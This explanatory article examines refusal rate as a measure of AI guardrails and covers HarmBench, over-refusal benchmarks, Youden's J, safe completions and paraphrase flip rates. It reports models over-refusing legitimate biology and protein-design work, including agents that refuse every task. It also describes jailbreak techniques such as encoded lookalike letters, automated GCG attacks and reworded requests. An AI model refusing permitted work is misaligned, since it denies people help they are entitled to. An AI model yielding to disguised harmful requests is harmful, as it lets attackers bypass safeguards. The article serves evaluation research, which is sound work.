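# Refusal rate as a measure of AI guardrails: what it misses and what to measure instead

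## What is a refusal rate, and why is it used to judge guardrails?

A refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that an AI system declines. The requests are normally harmful, such as asking for a scam email or for help breaking into a company's network, so a high rate counts as good. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use the figure to describe their guardrails, meaning any measures that stop a system from giving harmful help. When OpenAI explained the safeguards on its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers use the figure too. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index on December 1 that combines refusal rate with compliance on harmless requests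 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

### How a request passes through a system

Several parts of a product can decline a request. The first is usually an input filter, which can block a request before the main model receives it. Many input filters are classifiers, models that only sort text into permitted and forbidden. If a request gets past the filter, the main model may decline it because its developer trained it to. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as instilling "refusal mechanisms", by which a model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. If the model answers, an output filter checks the text before the user gets it, or cuts it off partway. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes filters that work on the model's internal activity while it processes the request. OpenAI added some of these, called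 activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6.

Products arrange the layers differently. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put one classifier on the input and another on the output. Its successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a single classifier that checks the request alone, then checks each part of the reply together with the conversation so far, because some replies look harmless out of context. AI agents have more places to guard because they also act through other software. Microsoft lists four for its own platform: the user's input, the action an agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. OpenAI also searches for misuse offline, after the fact, and disrupts it.

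Wang and colleagues use the word "guardrail" only for external filters, but they point out that a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter misses it. If a trained model failed on 10% of harmful requests, a filter missed 10% of the resulting answers, and the two kinds of failure were independent, 1% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer. That estimate is optimistic, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

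The layers also make refusals harder to count. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Handle streaming refusals*, lists three forms a refusal can take. The model may decline in ordinary text. A classifier may stop a reply partway through, in which case the response carries a "refusal" tag and may contain the beginning of an answer. The request may also fail a validation check and return an error code. A tester who only searches replies for apologies will miss the last two. Testing a bare model, without the company's filters, also measures a different system from the one customers use.

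### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. A token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is its score and *T* is the temperature.

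Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model at a temperature of 1 has only two ways to begin its reply to a certain harmful request, and that it begins with a refusal 95% of the time and with compliance 5% of the time. The rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 reduces the share of compliant openings to about 2.5%, and raising it to 1.5 increases the share to about 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, and the request should get the same answer every time.

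Testers use different temperatures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 0.8 in one experiment, which is the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, for efficiency. Their procedure records one answer per request, but users of a product with a higher temperature would get a range of answers.

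### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A refusal rate is the number of queries a model rejects divided by the number it receives. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists such measures without endorsing them, calls this the "reject rate".

A judge decides whether a reply counts as a refusal. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for stock phrases, or another model. Judges tend to agree more on whether a reply is a refusal than on how harmful it is, but the choice of judge still matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated judges with human labels and found differences large enough to change a study's conclusions.

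A jailbreak is an input written to make a system give help that its guardrails are meant to block. Jailbreak researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a response that the judge considers harmful. In Mazeika and colleagues' version, each attack input scores 1 if the judge finds that the reply exhibits the harmful behavior and 0 otherwise, and the ASR is the average of these scores.

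Refusal rate and ASR don't always add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. A model that refuses 90% of requests may give harmful answers to fewer than 10%, since some replies may be off topic or too vague to help anyone. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success for the attacker even if the code contains mistakes, because they want to measure safeguards separately from skill. StrongREJECT, another widely used judge, checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, so it might count the same broken code only in part.

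Either figure also needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and budget they have. A refusal rate on plainly worded requests applies to an attacker who asks once and gives up, but much less to a group with money, automated tools and several weeks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) singles out HarmBench, the test that Mazeika and colleagues built, for specifying its threat model clearly, whereas many earlier collections mixed requests from different sources and scored them ad hoc.

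### From a list of requests to a percentage

HarmBench is also an example of how a list turns into a score. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Using it as a guide, they wrote by hand requests that would violate laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as writing encryption code, which is as useful for security software as for ransomware. They also wanted many of the requests to be for things that a search engine could not supply. One of them tried Google on 20 requests sampled from an older list, AdvBench, and found answers to half of them, but found none for 20 HarmBench requests that come with their own background text. The finished list has 510 entries, 400 in text alone and 110 with images.

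Stanford's HELM project runs HarmBench's text requests on its public safety leaderboard. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* entry documents one version of the run, with 400 requests and 81 models. HELM sends each request directly to each model, without adding an attack, and collects one reply, for a total of 32,400. A judge then grades every reply for safety. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which launched the leaderboard with a smaller set of 321 HarmBench requests, used two language models as judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and averaged their ratings. The judges had to be chosen carefully because a language model's own guardrails can keep it from grading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of the replies in one difficult batch and often refused to grade the rest. Finally, HELM averages the ratings over all the requests and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

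The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used these results in November 2025. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok-4 0.40. Newer models have since replaced all four. The score is an average rating of harmlessness, so 0.98 only roughly means that GPT-5 declined 98 requests in every 100. A reply that stays safe without declining can get full marks, and a partly harmful one can get some. On a list of 400 requests, a single reply can change the score by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

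HELM's standard run leaves out a large part of HarmBench's original design. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to compare attacks, and tested 18 methods of turning a harmful goal into an input, with the plain request as the baseline. An attack method generates inputs for each goal, the model responds, and a classifier trained for the purpose labels whether the attack worked. Two scores labelled HarmBench can therefore come from very different tests.

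### The case for refusal rate

Testing guardrails with plain requests takes little computing time, because a fixed list of requests already exists, and an automated judge can grade the replies without experts. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG, an automated attack that searches for effective inputs, took 20 minutes to produce a single input against a small model on a high-end chip. At that rate, producing 400 inputs for one model would take more than five days on the same chip.

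A fixed list also makes results repeatable, which safety testing needed. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. Changing how much text the model generated before it was judged could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. Kaiyom and colleagues describe similar inconsistency in company reporting, citing a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. They also note that the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five models without naming them. With a public list and a stated procedure, outsiders can repeat the test and argue about individual replies. The result is also a percentage, which a customer or a legislator can understand without training in machine learning.

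A refusal-rate test is also much like a real situation in which someone types a harmful request in ordinary words, out of anger or curiosity, with no plan for what to do if the answer is no. Guardrails that work only against such people are still useful.

The best argument for refusal rate, though, is that a bad result is hard to explain away. HELM also runs SimpleSafetyTests, which Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* entry describes as 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. A system that helps with many of these is unsafe, and a finer measurement would not change that. Kaiyom and colleagues call the test a low bar but found that models did not fully clear it in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each refused every request except one, for which they wrote an email persuading strangers to hand over money. A good result supports a much weaker conclusion. MLCommons,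 an industry consortium, explains in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that high grades on its own fixed test mean lower risk relative to other available models, "not that it is risk free".

### What has to be true for a high score to mean safety

A reader who concludes that a system's guardrails are good because it declined 98% of the list is making several assumptions that the test does not check.

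Judging guardrails by a refusal rate assumes that the test requests resemble what people really ask. MLCommons acknowledges that its prompts are artificial, and HarmBench deliberately leaves out requests with both good and bad uses, where a system needs the most discernment. Testers can check the resemblance against real traffic, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests from actual use. Testing each request once also assumes that one attempt is enough. Because responses are sampled, a system may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so testers can send the same request many times and count the refusals. Finally, if the score is to measure how a system handles a harmful goal rather than one sentence expressing it, the wording should not matter. Testers can check this by rewriting each request while keeping its meaning and seeing whether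 the decision changes.

A fixed list of prompts also simulates an attacker who doesn't learn from refusals. Real attackers read the refusal and try something else, over a long conversation if necessary. Researchers can imitate them with people or programs that choose each attempt based on the last reply.

The remaining assumption is that declining is the right outcome. A system that declined everything would score 100%, so a test needs harmless requests as well. Even for harmful requests, simply refusing may not be best. OpenAI lists "safely completing unsafe requests" among its goals for Astra, so a useful and harmless answer can count as a success. Checking this takes a judge that assesses the reply's content as well as whether the model declined.

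Most of these checks concern how little rewording, repetition, effort or money it takes to turn a refusal into harmful help, which could be called boundary fragility. Two systems with the same refusal rate can differ widely in boundary fragility. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Wang and colleagues call the work on guardrails fragmented and propose a framework that weighs protection against the computation it requires and the harmless requests it blocks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, instead estimates what it would cost an attacker to break a system reliably. Neither figure can be worked out from the other alone, because a system that fails only once in a thousand attempts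 may still be cheap to break if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent.

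## Does a higher refusal rate mean better judgement?

A system's refusal rate on harmful requests can rise because the system has become better at recognizing harm, or because it now refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

Suppose system X refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, while system Y refuses 98 and 90. Y's maker could truthfully advertise a higher refusal rate on harmful requests, but Y treats the two kinds of request almost alike. Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic medicine, puts a number on the difference:

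*J* = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

X scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and Y scores 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. A perfect system scores 1. A system that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random scores 0. A negative score means the system refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

Systems that behave differently can have the same J. A system that refuses 80% of harmful requests and no harmless ones scores 0.80, as does one that refuses every harmful request and 20% of harmless ones. A school and a chemistry lab would probably want different systems, so the two rates should appear alongside J. The score also depends on which requests the tester labels harmful or harmless, and in fields such as biology those labels can be disputed.

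### Tests with harmless requests

XSTest, the first test devoted to over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry describes the full set of 450 items, which also includes unsafe lookalikes so that a tester can catch both excessive caution and unsafe help. The entry lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well.

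OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models from eight families and found that the models with stronger safety alignment also tended to refuse more harmless requests, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). That correlation is a good reason not to read a refusal rate by itself.

Refusal training can make a model refuse questions it should answer. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse hazardous biology questions, then tested on virology questions that overlap with them in subject but that it should answer. After plain refusal training, the model was as likely to refuse a virology question as a hazardous question in the same part of the subject range, and in some of that range the likelihood reached 100%. When the model was trained to predict the answer at the same time as it learned to refuse, it went back to answering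 the overlapping virology questions.

XSTest and OR-Bench use undisguised prompts, whereas tests of jailbreaks often leave out harmless requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test from the data company Scale AI, includes both adversarial prompts and harmless requests. Experts wrote the adversarial prompts, which are about threats to national security and public safety. The full set has 1,010 of them, 500 of which are public. A panel of language models grades each reply using four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt.

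Every adversarial prompt also has a benign counterpart, which, as Scale Labs explains, tests for over-refusal. The pairing helps testers see what a system is reacting to. If it refuses both prompts, it may be avoiding the whole subject. If it refuses only the harmful one, the subject alone can't explain the decision. If the harmful and benign prompts came from two unrelated lists, a system could do well just by refusing questions about weapons and answering questions about cooking.

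### RefusalBench

RefusalBench matches its prompts more closely. It has 141 prompts in 47 triples, and the prompts in each triple pose the same protein-design task with a different target. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to another. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus*. Dual-use knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Weidener and colleagues assign prompts to these three tiers using official lists and database labels, such as the US register of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between tiers and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier.

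In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to 19 models, five times each. Other language models classified the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first on J, at 0.787. The table gives their figures for seven of the models. Its last two columns come from a separate set of 15 prompts that they think any well-aligned model should refuse.

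| Model | Refusals, all 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | J, dual-use minus benign | 15 should-refuse prompts | J, should-refuse minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% | 0.421 |
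| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 is close to the imaginary system Y. It had the highest refusal rate of all, but it refused benign prompts nearly as often as dual-use ones. Claude Opus moved in the same direction between versions. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so version 4.7 could not improve there. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than 4.6, which would look like progress if only refusal rates were measured, but 21 of those prompts were benign, and its J fell by about 65%.

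Refusals of benign requests also varied with the task. The four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein but 84% of requests to design an enzyme, even though the targets were equally innocuous. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the system responds to how directly someone could apply the output, though they can't rule out a keyword filter.

A filter probably produces many of the refusals. Of the 2,223 refusals from Claude models, 2,218 cited safety policy, which suggests that a few standard responses were applied to many prompts. The results therefore describe Anthropic's service as customers use it, including its filters, and reveal little about the models alone. An operator's instructions can also affect the refusal rate. On a 36-prompt subset, telling Amazon Nova Pro to refuse when in doubt raised its refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.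 Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed above 94% under every instruction tested.

Over-refusal is more disruptive when software sends the requests. A scientist who gets a needless refusal can rephrase the question or use another model. In an automated pipeline that predicts a structure, designs a sequence and then simulates it, a refusal at any step can end the run. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

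### Is refusing a dual-use request correct?

The J score that ranks Grok first is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, with borderline prompts left out. It counts both direct refusals and replies that deflect to a different task. The paper's methods section defines refusal differently, including empty or off-topic replies but excluding deflections. Under that definition, Grok's dual-use rate would stay the same, but GPT-5.4 Mini's would fall from 42% to 31%. With only 47 prompts in each tier, small differences in J, such as that between Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.677) and Opus 4.6 (0.667), mean very little.

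A bigger problem is that this calculation counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. Those prompts still have a legitimate research context. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could lead to an antidote or a contamination test. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only a review by independent experts could establish whether these refusals were warranted, and they did not commission one.

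Their 15 should-refuse prompts, whose wording is not public, are a partial answer. They explicitly ask for help optimizing something harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. Using them as the harmful set leaves Grok in first place but raises Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth to second. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused only 11% of them. The sample is small, but a change this large suggests that recognizing a blatantly harmful request and weighing an ambiguous one are separate skills.

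One can also defend the opposite premise, that a system ought to answer the dual-use prompts, because they describe real research, and refuse only the 15. Subtracting the refusal rate on the dual-use prompts from the rate on those 15 gives 0.83 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok drops to 0.18, and the Claude models drop to zero because they refused everything in both sets. So Grok's lead depends on a view about which biology questions are too dangerous to answer, and refusal counts don't show whether that view is right.

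All five authors work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, which makes benchmarks and models for biology and chemistry. The company has an interest in models that answer biologists' questions, and the authors report that models have refused such questions from them, so their choice of which prompts to call legitimate deserves close scrutiny. The counts are easier to trust because the 141 prompts, the code and the classifications are public.

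### Why disguised requests need a harmless comparison

Some attacks encode a request, for example by replacing its letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Testers usually encode only harmful requests and report how many the model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) encoded harmless requests as well. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their "harm gap" is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, the same calculation as Youden's J.

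In ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. With lookalike letters, it refused 99% of both, and the gap disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in lookalike letters but only 30% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.61. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama first, even though it had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

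The usual test, which measures refusals of harmful requests only, can be misleading. When requests were encoded rather than written in ordinary text, Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 38% to 91% on harmful requests, but also from 1% to 63% on harmless ones. The first increase alone would suggest that encoding made the model safer. Across the four models, encoding narrowed the range of refusal rates on harmful requests from 57 percentage points to 8, but widened the range on harmless requests from 15 points to 69.

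Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the strange letters caused the loss of discrimination. Encoded requests usually come inside a template that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it, so the researchers put the same template around ordinary text. The template caused the loss on two of the four models, and the letters caused it on a third. With a second kind of character substitution, Llama's gap was 0.18 instead of zero, so it does not lose all discrimination under every encoding. Mistral refused every request in the second encoding because it couldn't read them, so it would have appeared perfectly safe on a test that used only harmful requests.

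Leaving out this comparison can also hide improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed one model family through three stages of a published training recipe. The refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, but the harm gap on encoded requests rose from 0.20 to 0.46.

A company might reasonably refuse all text in lookalike letters on the grounds that few honest users write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. But such a rule would block a format, and its success would not be evidence that the model understands what it is refusing. Over-refusal tests on ordinary text would not show whether the model was responding to the format or the content. Zhang and colleagues searched XSTest and OR-Bench for any mention of encoding or obfuscation and found none.

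### How much should a needless refusal count?

The safety index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted mean of two rates, refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. It draws on five tests. Four are Artificial Analysis's own versions of public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and the fifth uses common adversarial techniques. The harmful and harmless requests cover the same types of harm.

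The arithmetic is easiest to see with an ordinary weighted average:

*S* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*

Here *R* is the refusal rate on harmful requests, *C* is the compliance rate on harmless ones, and *w* is the weight on refusal. If every reply either refuses or complies, *C* is 1 minus the over-refusal rate. At *w* = ½ the score equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it ranks systems as *J* does. Raising *w* rewards caution. At an illustrative *w* of two-thirds, a system that refuses everything scores 0.67 and one that answers everything scores 0.33. System X still scores 0.90 and system Y scores 0.69. Y would overtake X only if *w* were above about 0.91.

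Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by the kind of harm it tests for. The first version of its index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as those involving child safety or chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. Leaving these out makes it less likely that a system scores well by refusing something it should have answered, but it also makes the index less informative about the dual-use questions on which RefusalBench found large differences.

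Equal weights also imply a value judgement. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless, so one percentage point is a single harmful request or 999 harmless ones. J weights the two percentage points equally, so answering one harmful request lowers the score as much as refusing 999 harmless ones. That penalty seems far too large if the harmful request is for a clumsy scam email, and too small if it is for working instructions for a biological weapon. The right weights depend on the harm and on how common such requests are, so no single weighting will suit every product.

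The index also measures different parts of the system for different models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without separate safety classifiers. This reasonably imitates what a determined attacker could do, but a company that adds its own filters to an open model shouldn't expect the refusal rate shown in the index.

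### When a partial answer is better than a refusal

A refusal rate counts a reply with every dangerous detail removed the same as a complete set of instructions, because neither is a refusal. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of the dual-use prompts, 17% and 14%. But Gemini gave full help on 16% and partial help on 64%, while MiniMax gave full help on 65% and partial help on 19%. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth.

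A partial answer isn't necessarily safe. Weidener and colleagues note that it could be anything from a "full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer" to a redirection toward harmless information, and they did not examine the replies closely enough to say which was more common. About a third of the partial answers from those nine models cited a safety concern, but a warning doesn't remove any dangerous content that follows it.

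OpenAI has deliberately trained models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. To show that intent can be hard to judge, OpenAI gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a student or someone building explosives. Its older model o3 fully answered one detailed question of this kind but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications but pointed the user to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

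The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, it produces replies and receives a reward for each:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The reward is the helpfulness score *h* multiplied by the safety score *s*, both of which run from 0 to 1. To use invented values, a full answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore can't make up for a severe safety violation by being more helpful, and it gains little from refusing when it could have helped safely.

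OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. The old rule depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model can give a broad overview when a user asks about car thieves' methods. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to hurt someone, even when the information would otherwise be permissible.

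To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They collected four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on benign and malicious ones. They also report that its failures were less severe and its replies more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking showed similar patterns, although those models differ in many other ways. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which used a model to grade the replies against its own content policy.

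A safer system can therefore have a lower refusal rate. Suppose a model trained to refuse gets 100 dual-use requests, refuses 60 and gives harmful answers to 20. Its successor refuses 20, gives safe partial answers to 70 and harmful answers to 10. The refusal rate falls by two-thirds and the number of harmful answers halves. RefusalBench's main J would penalize this change because it credits only refusals on dual-use prompts.

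Later work suggests keeping some refusals and being careful about what counts as a safe partial answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between refusing and answering unchanged, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. A refusal rate would not reflect this improvement, because each of these replies still counts as a refusal.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how safe partial answers are. It ran 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. High-level answers to the dual-use prompts were unsafe surprisingly often. An answer with no step-by-step instructions can still explain how something works or where its weak points are. Replies were much safer when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Replies were less safe when models were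 asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when they were asked for a plan, perhaps because a request for a plan is more obviously risky.

Uppaal and colleagues count a model as safe on a task only if it handles all three versions safely. This is stricter than averaging, where good results on the other two versions can make up for failures on the dual-use one. A system that refused everything would still get full marks, so they also report a utility score that multiplies safety by helpfulness. Safety is all or nothing in this score, unlike in the reward OpenAI uses in training, so an unsafe reply scores zero. GPT-5.4 did best with an average of 0.56, and the mean across all 20 models was 0.42. A score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because the average includes malicious requests, and a model can often do little to help with those safely.

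## How often does rewording a request change the decision?

Testers can check whether a refusal depends on phrasing by sending a system a paraphrase set, which is several wordings of the same request.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. The average refusal rate was between 75% and 82% for every wording. But 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the original wording and a harmful reply in at least one other.

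### Building a paraphrase set

A tester rewrites a request several times, discards any version that asks for something different, and sends the rest to every system under the same conditions. Many language models refuse to rephrase a harmful request, or soften it, so Zhou and colleagues used machine translation, which doesn't refuse, for three of their four rewordings: translating the request into a distant language and back, translating it into Chinese, and putting Chinese noun phrases into the English sentence. They used a language model for the fourth, which turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question.

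It helps to list in advance what a rewording must keep the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied which of two problems a model would deal with first, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 questions. The rewrites had to keep the setting, the numbers and the order of the options, and could not add new hazards or moral rules. The researchers kept 262 rewrites, read 50 and found no changes of meaning. *Mood Matters* (2026) is more controlled and varies only grammar, such as whether a request is a command or a question. It has seven versions of each of 200 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 100 are harmless but on related subjects.

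Software can help check whether a reworded request still asks for the same thing. It turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the two embeddings are. But the similarity score can stay high even when one important word differs. Adding "legally" to a question about opening someone's filing cabinet barely changes the sentence, but it may turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

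Zhou and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each rewrite with its original. It rated the intent as unchanged in 92% to 94% of the translated versions but only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had become abstract. Leaving out the failed rewrites made little difference. The share of requests for which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one harmful answer fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. But Claude also graded the answers, so a flaw in its judgment could have affected both steps.

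The rest of the prompt also has to stay fixed, since the operator's instructions can change the refusal rate, as they did in RefusalBench.

### Ordinary paraphrase and deliberate disguise

An ordinary paraphrase is another natural way to ask for the same thing. A disguise is wording meant to keep the system from recognizing the request, often by attaching a second task. Both can preserve the goal, but they belong to different threat models because anyone might get past a guardrail with a paraphrase, even without trying, while a disguise takes intent and some skill.

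*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests whether refusals weaken when the same request moves between registers of Bengali, a language whose formal and everyday forms differ markedly. This is ordinary variation, so the results shouldn't be averaged with those from disguised requests, which usually succeed much more often.

### Counting the changes

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of paraphrase sets in which a system refuses at least one wording and answers at least one other:

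*F* = number of sets with mixed decisions ÷ number of sets

Suppose systems A and B each get 100 harmful requests, with each request worded ten ways. Both refuse 900 of the 1,000 prompts, a refusal rate of 90%. System A refuses nine wordings of every request and answers one. System B refuses every wording of 90 requests and answers every wording of the other 10. The flip rate, the share of requests for which rewording changes the decision, is 100% for A and zero for B. Someone willing to try all ten wordings could get an answer to any of the 100 requests from A, but to only 10 from B.

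A tester can also distinguish A from B by calculating the refusal rate within each set and taking the standard deviation of those rates. It is zero for A, whose rate is 90% in every set, and 30 percentage points for B, whose rate is 100% in some sets and zero in the others. A large standard deviation means the failures are concentrated in particular requests. Neither the flip rate nor the standard deviation works as a safety score by itself, since a system that answered every harmful request would score zero on both.

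The table gives some of Zhou and colleagues' results. Its last column comes from the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which they reworded in the same ways.

| Model | Refusal rate, lowest to highest wording | Harmful answer to original wording | Harmful answer to at least one of five wordings | Harmless prompts answered at first but refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80.8–89.2% | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
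| GPT-4o | 87.6–91.6% | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5–80.0% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6–71.6% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4–85.7% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o's refusal rate varied by only four percentage points across the five wordings, but the share of requests with a harmful answer more than doubled when a harmful answer to any of the wordings counted. No single wording was the worst for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared rewordings with the original in 20 tests, and only 6 showed a statistically significant change in harmful answers, mostly a decrease. Because so few answers changed, the tests could have missed small effects.

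Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71% of the original requests and 59% of the Chinese versions, yet its rate of harmful answers fell from 15% to 8%. Part of that drop may be an artifact, because the researchers cut replies off at 256 tokens, perhaps before any harmful detail appeared.

A model can change its decision even when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B did so on 32% of 876 harmful prompts when only the random seed and temperature varied. Testers therefore need to repeat the original wording as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues sent each original request five times at temperature 0 to two of their models, and no safe reply became harmful, so rewording caused the changes in at least those two models.

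The flip rate also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. In Zhou and colleagues' data, of the requests where at least one of five wordings changed the decision, a single wording changed it for 53% on average, and at least one of three wordings changed it for 85%. A flip rate from five wordings is therefore not comparable with one from 25.

The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that when models were asked to judge offensiveness, they wrongly refused more often if the prompt did not insist on an answer. On a test of logical inference, the wording made little or no difference. The rewrites in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* also produced no statistically reliable change in any of four models.

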